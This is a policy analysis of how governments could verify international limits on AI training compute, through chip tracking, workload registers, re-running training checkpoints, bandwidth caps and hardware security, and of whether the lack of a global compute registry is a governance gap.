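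Companies disagree, at least in public, about whether the requirements are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm this. Two weeks later it decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes Foster's account more believable, at least for newer chips.

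The Chip Security Act's prospects improved considerably in early December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December. Five days later a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes the Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The measure was not yet law, but Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote within days.

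### Checking what the chips did

Once A knows where B's chips are, it still has to find out whether B has used them for a forbidden run. A low-detail workload register would be a reasonable start. For each large job, B's data centres would record the customer, the number of chips, the start and end times, and whether the chips were training a model or running one. Cloud providers already keep much of this information, and the register would not require them to reveal any code or data.

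Such a register records how country B says it used its chip-hours. B could still list a forbidden training run as ordinary work for customers, so country A has to check some entries against other evidence.

A training transcript provides that evidence. While training a model, B saves the code, the order of the training data, the random settings and regular copies of the model, called checkpoints. It immediately gives A a cryptographic fingerprint of each item. The fingerprint doesn't disclose the contents, but it would no longer match if B changed them later. A then chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints at random. For each interval, a verifier repeats the training from the first checkpoint and compares the result with B's next one.

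Take a declared run on 20,000 H100s that lasts 145 days, with a checkpoint every hour. It has 3,480 intervals. If B has falsified 5% of them in a way that repeating the work would expose, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a problem:

60 intervals × 20,000 chips × 1 hour = 1.2 million chip-hours

1.2 million chip-hours ÷ 1,000 chips = 1,200 hours, or 50 days

The checks use less than 2% of the compute of the original run. At $1.80 per H100-hour, the price Heim assumes, they would cost about $2.2 million. Storing the checkpoints is also a burden. At 12 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a model with 400 billion parameters takes about 5 terabytes, and the checkpoints for the whole run take about 17 petabytes. Saving checkpoints more often would reduce the compute needed for each check but increase the storage.

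The same mathematics applies to a search for hidden training in the workload register. B's million chips supply about 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, and a 10^26 FLOP run at 40% utilisation needs about 69 million, or 0.8% of the total. If A divides the year's work into equal blocks, it has to check about 380 at random for a 95% chance of selecting part of the hidden run. But if the test wrongly flags 1% of honest blocks, A will have about four false alarms to investigate. An agreement would need a way to resolve them before anyone accused B of cheating.

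### Why re-running is difficult

Exact repetition is hard because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. These differences can grow over a long calculation. A verifier has to accept small mismatches, and a dishonest operator may be able to hide a false record within the permitted range. Researchers have found ways to fool early versions of this test, called "proof of learning". Baker and colleagues list better tests for deceptive code and data among the unsolved technical problems.

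Researchers have made progress on reproducing the outputs of trained models. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times, with random word choice turned off, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied mostly because the system grouped requests differently depending on how busy it was. After the team rewrote the relevant calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 normally. These results suggest that operators could make their models' answers reproducible, though the models would run noticeably slower. They do not show that the method would work against a state trying to deceive the verifier.

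A verifier also needs somewhere to repeat the work. B will not send its best model to a data centre that A controls, and A will not trust a result from one that B controls. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

Even perfect re-running confirms only the work B declared. A also has to know whether the declared jobs used all the available capacity. If B understated its utilisation, it could finish the declared work early and use the remaining time for undeclared work. Power meters would help because busy chips draw more electricity, but Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better models of how much power an efficient workload should use.

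Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings and similar measurements alone could identify a workload that B was trying to disguise. The method might become practical if B temporarily gave inspectors access to its code. The inspectors could then record the power use of known training jobs and compare later readings with those records.

### Limits on the network

Inspectors could instead make a large training run impractical by limiting how fast groups of chips exchange data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to anything outside the group. The group could still answer customers' questions, because text takes up little space. Training one model across many such groups would be extremely slow, because they would have to exchange updates to its parameters over those slow connections.

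Suppose the outside connection carries 10 megabits per second. If the 128 chips produce 100,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, they need only 3.2 megabits per second. But the updates for a model with 400 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, would take more than seven days to send once:

(4 × 10^11 × 2 × 8 bits) ÷ 10^7 bits per second = 6.4 × 10^5 seconds, or 7.4 days

A group of 128 H100s working alone at 40% utilisation would need more than 60 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The method is appealing because inspectors only have to check the cables and make sure nobody adds new ones, without seeing B's code or customers' data. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably need only minor changes to existing technology.

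The bandwidth limit has some weaknesses. Developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so a limit that works in 2026 may be too loose a few years later. Video services need much more bandwidth than text, and an exception for them would create a way around the limit. Reinforcement learning may also be harder to prevent, because much of it consists of producing text, which the limit allows. B could not use the restricted chips for lawful large training runs, so it would have to keep other chips without the limit and accept closer monitoring of them.

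### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine many of these methods in six largely independent layers. They argue that any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own, and that using several together would compensate for errors in individual layers.

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed logs of what each chip did | The parties may not trust the chip's supplier, and older chips may need replacing | Needs substantial research |
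| Network taps | A copy of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip | Needs substantial research |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use, combined with partial re-running | The parties need trusted computers and better models of power use | Needs substantial research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Largely ready |
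| Interviews with staff | Accounts that inspectors can compare | People may lie successfully | Largely ready |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and hacked data | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence | Already in use for other purposes |

Features inside chips could eventually give the smallest margin of error, because they record a chip's work most directly. Some already exist. Secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved software, and confidential computing keeps data encrypted or isolated so that even the machine's owner can't read it. But companies designed these features mainly to protect customers from thieves, and under a treaty they would have to withstand a government that owned the machines.

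Current products are far from that standard. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors. The attack also undermined Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which relies on those processors. It required physical access to the server, which a state under inspection in an international agreement would always have.

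Devices beside the chips avoid some of this dependence on the chip's designer. One proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor next to each AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save parts of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test a version for existing chips in less than two years, not counting the time to manufacture and install the devices. Fitting one device to each of B's million chips would take another 500 days at 2,000 a day.

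Scher and Thiergart say most of the other technical methods would also take years of research before governments could use them. Baker and colleagues similarly expect states to be able to get around the hardware layers until there has been substantial progress. They recommend research funding, pilot programmes and teams that try to defeat each device. The methods based on staff could provide some assurance sooner, though probably not enough on their own for two governments that deeply distrust each other.

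The layers may also be less independent in practice than they look in a table. If three methods each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation and fail for unrelated reasons, at least one will succeed 87.5% of the time. But a state that controls a data centre's staff, power supply and visitor access could interfere with several methods at once. The chance that at least one succeeds could then be much closer to 50%.

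### Inspection and secrecy

Companies and states have good reasons to limit what inspectors see. A model's weights may be worth billions of dollars, and a thief who copies them gets the benefit of the whole training run. Training code can reveal methods that competitors don't have. Customers' conversations may be private, and armed forces will not want a rival to learn what they use AI for. Even a list of locations could help someone plan an attack.

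One way to protect the inspected state's privacy is to collect less information, though this gives the verifier fewer ways to notice a lie. Baker and colleagues focus on very large uses of compute, which already leaves out most companies and researchers. A location check can reveal only a chip's approximate position. Inspectors can count racks without access to the software, and a workload register can describe a job as "training, 5,000 chips, 30 days" without naming the model.

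Where a verifier needs sensitive data, a trusted computer can analyse it without either party seeing it. The computer would run only code that both had approved and release a short result, such as whether a checkpoint matched. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar method for testing another country's model. The parties would also compare the tested weights with those in use, so that the tested country could not submit a harmless substitute. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions to be available soon but warn that current chips may not be secure enough against a powerful state.

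Both sides also have to trust the devices. State B may suspect that A has hidden a transmitter in a power meter, while A may suspect that B has altered the readings. They could agree on an open design and make more devices than they need. Each side could then pick some at random to take apart before inspectors install the rest. By the same sampling formula, if A had tampered with 5% of the devices, B would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one of them in a random sample of 60. B's experts would still have to find the alteration.

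A monitoring device that can also disable the chips poses a different danger, because whoever controlled it could shut down another country's AI services during a dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Another option is to leave out the disabling function, so that the device only reports what it finds.

Access and technology can partly replace each other. Scher and Thiergart believe countries could probably verify many AI agreements even very soon, if governments were willing to open their data centres. If A and B signed their agreement in 2027, they would have to rely mainly on visits, cameras, interviews and simple network limits. Secure devices could later allow fewer and less intrusive visits, but only if governments funded the research before they needed the results.

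## Is the missing registry a governance gap?

Reliable verification would take years of research and much diplomatic effort, so governments have to decide whether they need a registry. The lack of one is a governance gap only if it keeps some authority from making a decision well. Supporters of a registry can name several such decisions. Critics mostly answer that governments can manage without one, or that a registry would do more harm than the ignorance it would remove.

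### The case for calling it a gap

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals published since 2023 and gives three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules. The hardware supply chain is global, so checking compliance will probably require international cooperation. Harm from AI also crosses borders, and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety.

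The first reason is the most relevant to a registry, because a state can't enforce a duty abroad without knowing whether anyone has broken it. If Brazil required its developers to protect any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a Brazilian company could still train one on rented chips in Malaysia. Brazil would learn of this only if the company or the data centre chose to report it. The law would burden honest developers, while others could avoid it by not reporting.

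A registry could also reveal a sudden build-up. The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so an average country's stock would grow by about 27% a quarter:

2.6^(1/4) ≈ 1.27

With quarterly figures, other governments would quickly notice if a country doubled its stock of chips in three months. Without the figures, they have to wait for someone to find the new buildings, and they may miss chips in storage altogether. Sastry and colleagues hope that transparency would calm competition between countries, but they concede that it can sometimes speed up a race. A government that thinks it is two years ahead may hurry if it discovers that its lead is six months. The argument for a registry is therefore stronger when governments tend to overestimate their rivals, as the United States did with Soviet missiles.

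The third argument is that any later agreement to limit or pause AI development would need a baseline of who has how much compute. Such an agreement is now discussed outside academia. Several American industry leaders called for a coordinated slowdown in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for systems that would let states verify one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

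Without a registry, negotiators may find it hard to produce a baseline count of chips when they need one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a count of their strategic weapons alongside the SALT II treaty in 1979, but each side already had a fairly good idea of the other's missile launchers from satellites, and chips are much harder to count from above.

Waiting also gives states a reason to overstate how many chips they have. If two rivals agree to freeze their stocks, a state with a million H100s could declare 1.3 million and then add 300,000 without appearing to break the agreement. Those extra chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about ten days at 40% utilisation. Records from before the negotiations would make the false figure harder to defend.

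### Where governments stand

The US government has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. At the UN in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, opposed "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the United States as the only country to push back at that meeting.

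Kratsios has since kept to this position. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that AI governance "must be local" and that some international efforts would deprive countries of self-determination. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

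American officials have been more open to narrow cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but says he is open to working with other countries on threats such as cyberattacks. Later in June, he offered partnerships among free-market economies as an alternative to global governance, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. By October, the Center on International Cooperation was describing a "narrow US–China deal" on incidents.

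China supports international oversight in general terms, provided it takes place within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative favours testing systems according to their risk and opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, an obvious reference to American chip controls. At the Security Council in September 2026, Ambassador Fu Cong asked countries to give equal weight to development and security, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. The following day, Trump claimed that China, like him, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". A few hours later, President Xi Jinping stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control.

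None of these statements commits China to declaring its chips. A chip registry would show how many smuggled American chips Chinese companies have and how many chips Huawei makes, so China would probably want something in return. Roytburg lists looser US chip controls among Xi's main requests that week.

Many other governments want some form of oversight. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the 2026 General Assembly, up from five in 2022. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, report that Türkiye asked for a UN convention, and that 22 leaders backed a Finnish and Norwegian appeal for testing before release, common standards and possibly a new international institution. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, slightly overstates the isolation of the White House and its allies by calling them "lonely". Russia's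 representative said each state should decide on its own controls, India's foreign minister defended every country's right to shape its own AI ecosystem, and Argentina's president opposed regulating in advance.

The proposals from Türkiye, Finland and Norway, as reported, do not include a compute registry either. Some form of oversight has much wider support than such a registry does.

### Sovereignty and speed

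The American objection deserves more serious consideration than the phrase "globalist scheme" suggests. Voters can remove a government whose AI rules they dislike, but they can't vote out an international body. A registry could also grow from a list into a permit system, because an organisation that already tracks every large cluster would be the obvious choice to approve new ones.

But a registry does not need that power, because members could limit it by treaty to receiving declarations. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said in 2025 that regulation would remain a matter for sovereign states. The United States already asks for information from other countries' territory through its remote-access rule. American opposition is evidence that a registry would be hard to create, but it doesn't show that a registry is unnecessary.

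Defenders of export controls can also argue that they are faster than international agreements. The November 2026 rule took effect two months before its public comment period ended, while the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement must all agree before they change a control list. This speed is a good reason not to wait for a treaty before stopping a suspicious shipment.

But a government can withdraw unilateral controls as quickly as it imposes them, as the United States did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Sastry and colleagues also point out that export controls target countries and companies because officials cannot reliably monitor what chips are used for. The controls therefore block harmless work as well as dangerous work and encourage the targeted country to build its own chip industry. Each chip that Huawei sells in place of an Nvidia chip is one fewer in American licence files, so over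 time the controls may reduce what the United States can see.

### Spies and attackers

A complete list of AI sites and their capacities would be useful to a hostile intelligence service, and an armed force could use it to choose targets. Sastry and colleagues say that a regulator's collection of such data would be "a uniquely attractive target" for espionage. Hackers could steal the data, and officials who move to a competing company or another country take their knowledge with them. A rival could use a leaked training-compute figure to estimate the cost of copying a model.

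How serious the gap is depends on what the registry would contain. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a precedent in its public database of the location and capacity of the world's power reactors. A similar list of large commercial data centres would add little to what a capable state can find out for itself, because satellite images already show the largest sites and analysts publish estimates of their power capacity.

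The objection is much stronger against a workload register, which could expose customers and research plans. It is also strong against listing military sites, which governments would almost certainly leave out. Leaving them out would make the registry safer but a much weaker check on an arms race.

### Entrenchment and exclusion

Some critics fear that compute rules would protect whoever is already ahead. Kratsios told the India summit that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents". Roytburg similarly argues that rich companies can most easily afford the testing and verification that Anthropic and OpenAI propose. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. Sastry and colleagues add that powerful companies might capture the authority that oversees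 compute.

Much depends on where a compute threshold is set. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review are mostly stricter than existing laws:

| Proposal | Threshold for regulation | Cost of a run that size at $1.80 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 FLOP | About $1,250 |
| Bilge | 10^23 FLOP | About $125,000 |
| Trager and others | 10^24 FLOP | About $1.25 million |
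| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP | About $12.5 million |

At the lowest threshold, a student with a modest grant could need a regulator's approval. Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP, and Miotti and Wasil propose a similar laboratory for models above 10^24 FLOP. Such rules would give one institution a great deal of power.

A registry can be much narrower than this. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of work by Sastry and colleagues, so officials could record them without registering most people's computers. A registry might also help critics of concentration, who now depend on private estimates of how much compute the largest companies own.

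Poorer countries worry more specifically about being left behind. Pakistan's foreign minister said he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The prime ministers of Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. Nigeria's vice president refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". China has tried to appeal to such countries through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026 with 29 members, including Pakistan.

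They have some reason to be suspicious. Sastry and colleagues note that steering chips towards states that can police them would mostly deny chips to poorer states. Kratsios criticised the Diffusion Rule for putting India in "a supposed second tier", yet the November rule singles out Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil for extra licence requirements. A freeze based on a registry would be even worse for latecomers, because countries other than the United States and China would have to share less than a fifth of the world's AI compute indefinitely.

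But many of these countries are already being monitored and can't monitor anyone in return. The United States now keeps licence files on Malaysia's chip imports, for example, but Malaysia can't see those files or find out how many chips the United States has. A registry in which every member reported the same things would be more equal. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants AI rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". A registry that met her condition and set no quotas would answer most of the objection about exclusion.

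### Futile restrictions and private data

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose containing AI by limiting access to it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and hardware costs keep falling, so containment would either fail or require extremely intrusive enforcement. It could also leave society dependent on a handful of models, so one flaw would affect everybody. They would put more effort into resilience, for instance by improving defences against cyberattacks.

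This argument is against restrictions, and a registry by itself restricts nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to gather better evidence about AI's risks, which could include compute records. Still, they could fairly reply that few governments would bother to count chips unless they expected to limit someone's supply. Their argument weakens the case for a registry meant mainly to enforce caps more than the case for one that helps governments understand what is happening.

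Epoch AI, a private research group, already estimates chip sales, ownership, data-centre capacity and smuggling without a treaty or any power to demand information. The Federal Reserve has used its data, so the estimates are evidently good enough for some official work. A government that only wants to know roughly how fast the world's compute is growing may need no more than these estimates.

Enforcing an agreement requires better evidence than Epoch AI provides. Epoch AI has located less than half of the world's AI compute and cannot make a company answer questions. Its high estimate for smuggled chips is more than five times its low estimate, and no government could credibly accuse another of breaking an agreement based on such a wide range. Epoch AI also relies on disclosures from companies, which could become more secretive.

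### Three decisions

Whether the absence is a gap depends on who is deciding what:

| Decision | What authorities have now | What they lack | Is the missing registry a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing an export rule | Licence files, customs records and tips | A record of later owners | In part, though a national registry would close most of it |
| Supervising a model sold in many countries | Access to the model and, in large markets, power over its provider | Comparable test results and prompt incident reports | Mostly not |
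| Keeping an agreement between rivals | Intelligence and satellite images | An agreed baseline and a way to check it | Yes, if the agreement limits compute |

An American official deciding whether to let a foreign company buy 5,000 more chips would like to know whether it still has the last 5,000 it bought, but often can't find out. The United States could fill this information gap itself by making exporters and owners of American chips report to a national registry, as the Chip Security Act would allow. It would also have good reason not to share its suspicions of smuggling with an international body, because the country receiving the smuggled chips might be a member.

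For importing countries such as Malaysia, however, the gap is international. Malaysian officials investigating whether a company's chips left the country lawfully may need sales records from the United States and customs records from wherever the chips went, but Malaysia can't order foreign companies or governments to provide them.

A regulator supervising a model has less use for a list of chips because it can test the model itself. In a market as large as the EU, it also has power over providers that want to keep their customers there. A registry would help the EU's AI Office check a compute figure just below 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission isn't bound by that threshold.

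Smaller markets have less influence over developers, but compute records would rarely solve their problem. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The government needed to know quickly what the agent had done and whether it could do the same again. Officials could not have learned either from the number of chips used to train it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked the Security Council that day for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Those would address Australia's problem much more directly. Compute records matter more for a model that its developer never releases, since regulators can't test a model they don't know about.

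Whether the missing registry is a governance gap between rival countries depends on what they agree to do. Amodei suggested starting with narrow commitments, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A compute registry would hardly help enforce that ban, because a specialised biological model can be small. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. That much compute would cost less than $125,000 at the price in the table above. The US–China arrangement on incidents also doesn't require either country to count chips.

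A cap on training runs or on total compute is different because regulators can't enforce it on training they don't know about. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could order a pause. No existing arrangement would let the institutes detect a training run that a state wanted to hide, so they could not pause it.

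No such treaty exists, so no government yet has to judge whether a rival is complying with one. But the American and Chinese governments already have to decide whether to negotiate limits. A government that would accept a limit if its rival kept to it may still refuse because it can't reliably detect cheating.

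## Which arrangements would close the gap?

Governments could close some of the gap with arrangements much smaller than a treaty. The five remedies below range from a shared form for existing regulators to a worldwide cap on training.

| Remedy | What is declared | Who checks | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common reporting form | Training compute and the data centres used | Regulators, by comparing records | The regulators, and lawmakers where secrecy rules forbid sharing |
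| Chip register | Each new AI chip, its owner and later transfers | The register's auditors | The states that make the chips and the machines that print them |
| US–China exchange | Large data centres and planned training runs | Each government, mostly through intelligence | The two presidents |
| Certifying or inspecting agency | National rules, or data centres and their use | International auditors or inspectors | A core group that includes the main chip exporters |
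| Treaty with compute caps | Every sizeable cluster and training run | Inspectors at the data centres | The United States and China, then nearly everyone else |

The Global Compute Registry proposed to the G7 falls between the common form and the chip register, since its members would declare large clusters but not individual chips.

### A common form for existing regulators

The EU, California and South Korea already require reports from developers, but each asks for different information. A developer above an agreed threshold would instead use a common form to report its total FLOP, the number format, the chip-hours used and the names of the data centres. Each regulator would then send the others the entries relevant to them.

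The invented training run in Malaysia and Brazil shows what this could add. Suppose the Emirati developer's documents gave its training compute as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, when it had really used 2 × 10^25. If the two data centres had reported renting it a total of 14 million H100-hours, the EU's AI Office could check the figure:

1.4 × 10^7 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed

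9 × 10^24 ÷ (5 × 10^25) = 18% utilisation

A competent developer would normally do much better than 18%, so the AI Office would have a reason to ask questions. But neither Malaysia nor Brazil currently requires data centres to report their customers' chip-hours. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could impose such requirements on cloud providers without waiting for a treaty.

The form could also carry test results. Scholefield and colleagues point out that a government institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so institutes would have to accept one another's findings. The British and American institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

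Tax authorities run a similar exchange. Under an OECD standard, banks report foreigners' accounts to the government of the country where they operate, which forwards the data to the account holder's home country. More than 100 jurisdictions take part, and in 2022 they exchanged information on about 123 million accounts. Countries must show that they can keep the data confidential before they receive any, which would also be a sensible rule for compute. The United States does not take part and runs its own scheme, under which it receives more data than it provides.

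The comparison with banking has two limits. A bank can report an account's balance, but a data centre operator knows only how many chip-hours it sold, not what the customer did with them. Tax authorities also have a stronger motive to keep exchanging account information, because it helps them recover money.

A common form would end the use of incompatible units and help regulators recognise a run split between participating countries. It would not address smuggled chips, hidden sites or developers in countries that stayed out.

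### A register kept by the chip-making states

A chip register would start at the factory. Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could together record almost every advanced AI chip made outside China, because their companies make the chips, the memory or the machines needed to produce them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) recommends exploring a register of hardware owners with a unique ID for each device.

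The most detailed plan for running one is for an international non-profit called the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database (OHGOOD). Manufacturers would send it an identifier for each new chip, and the buyer and seller would both confirm every later sale, for example within seven days. Without the buyer's confirmation, a smuggler could claim to have sold chips to a company that knew nothing of the sale. Cloud providers would report rentals, and owners would report chips that broke or disappeared. Chips sold to ordinary consumers would leave the register, but OHGOOD would keep a reference to the sale in case the chips later turned up in a data centre.

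In the invented case, this register would list one Emirati company as renting 2,500 H100s in Malaysia and another 2,500 in Brazil. Officials could see that the company had enough hardware for a large run, but not whether the run had taken place.

OHGOOD's plan includes a deposit to encourage accurate entries. A manufacturer might pay 5% of a chip's price, and the later owners would get it back in five yearly instalments as long as their entries were correct. On a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000, repaid at $400 a year. Only the manufacturers would have to adopt the scheme, so it would be easier to start than a treaty. But a smuggler who could add 10% to the price in China would still profit after losing the whole deposit. Raising the deposit would deter more smugglers but tie up more of honest buyers' money. Even at 5%, the deposits on a million such chips would come to $2 billion.

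A non-profit body cannot make anyone register, whereas governments can by blocking exports of unregistered chips, so a register run by the chip-making states would probably be more complete. Countries that distrust the United States might prefer the non-profit version. OHGOOD's plan would also make the register public by default, which would be hard to reconcile with the security objections to a detailed list of AI sites.

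Existing chips are a bigger problem for either version. If the world's stock of AI compute is about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the share made before a register that started then would shrink quickly:

| Years after the register starts | Share of compute made before it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 6% |

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn that the absolute number of unmonitored chips is what matters, even if their share falls. Until owners retired them, 50 million H100-equivalents would remain unregistered. MIRI is an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence.

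### Lessons from the UN arms register

The closest precedent for recording sales of sensitive hardware is the UN Register of Conventional Arms, created in 1991. Every year, governments report their exports and imports of seven kinds of heavy weapons, including tanks, warships and combat aircraft. The exporter and the importer are both meant to report each sale, so that anyone can compare the two entries. Reporting is voluntary, and there are no inspections.

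About 125 states reported to the register for 2001 but only around 50 did for 2012, and the number has stayed far below its peak. Coverage has fallen less than participation because many of the missing states had little or nothing to report and most large exporters kept reporting. The UN has estimated that the register covers more than 90% of the trade. A chip register would depend on even fewer exporters, so it could also work without many small importers.

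Taiwan's status is a more serious difficulty. China stopped reporting to the UN register in 1998 because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan, and did not resume until 2007. A chip register without Taiwan would miss most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would probably not take part in one that treated Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the approach used for nuclear power. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

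Yearly reports on chips would also be out of date by the time anyone read them. An army usually keeps a tank for decades, but a cloud provider can give a chip to a new user in minutes.

The register would largely solve the problem of unknown later owners, at least for new chips. It would also cover the large American stock if the United States agreed to list chips used at home. Huawei's chips would be missing unless China joined. The wider Pax Silica group includes every necessary founder except Taiwan, but it has shown no interest in such a register.

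### Declarations between the United States and China

The two countries with the most AI compute could also tell each other what they have. This would cover most of the world's stock without involving anyone else.

The United States and China talked about AI more often in 2026 than one would expect given their hostility over chips. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for serious AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were kept out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

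*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that President Xi's visit to Washington that week produced no formal AI agreement. But the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. China calls the talks an AI dialogue, while the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue".

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), the presidents planned to meet in Shenzhen the following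 week and then in Miami.

Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. It quotes Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) see some room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite American accusations that China steals AI technology.

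The reported agenda doesn't cover chips, data centres or training compute, but Scher and colleagues sketch how such talks could grow into an exchange of declarations. The two governments would begin with a joint statement, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Later, each would confidentially tell the other once a year about its most consequential AI systems, including their purpose, the hardware they run on, and the location and capacity of the data centres, but not the models' weights or algorithms. The governments would also give notice before training runs above an agreed threshold.

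The United States could not fill in such a declaration today, because no federal rule requires companies to report large clusters or training runs. American officials would need companies to volunteer the figures or Congress to pass a new law. China may already have better records than the United States does.

### What missile notifications can and cannot teach

Washington and Moscow have exchanged similar information about nuclear weapons. Under a 1988 agreement, each gives the other at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. Under the START I treaty of 1991, they also exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons sites and, as Scher and colleagues note, carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

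A notice before a large training run would be just as simple to send but much harder to check. Satellites detect a missile launch within minutes, so a country that failed to announce one would be caught. A data centre running a large training run looks like any other busy data centre from above. The exchange would therefore depend on honesty and intelligence work until the two countries allowed inspections.

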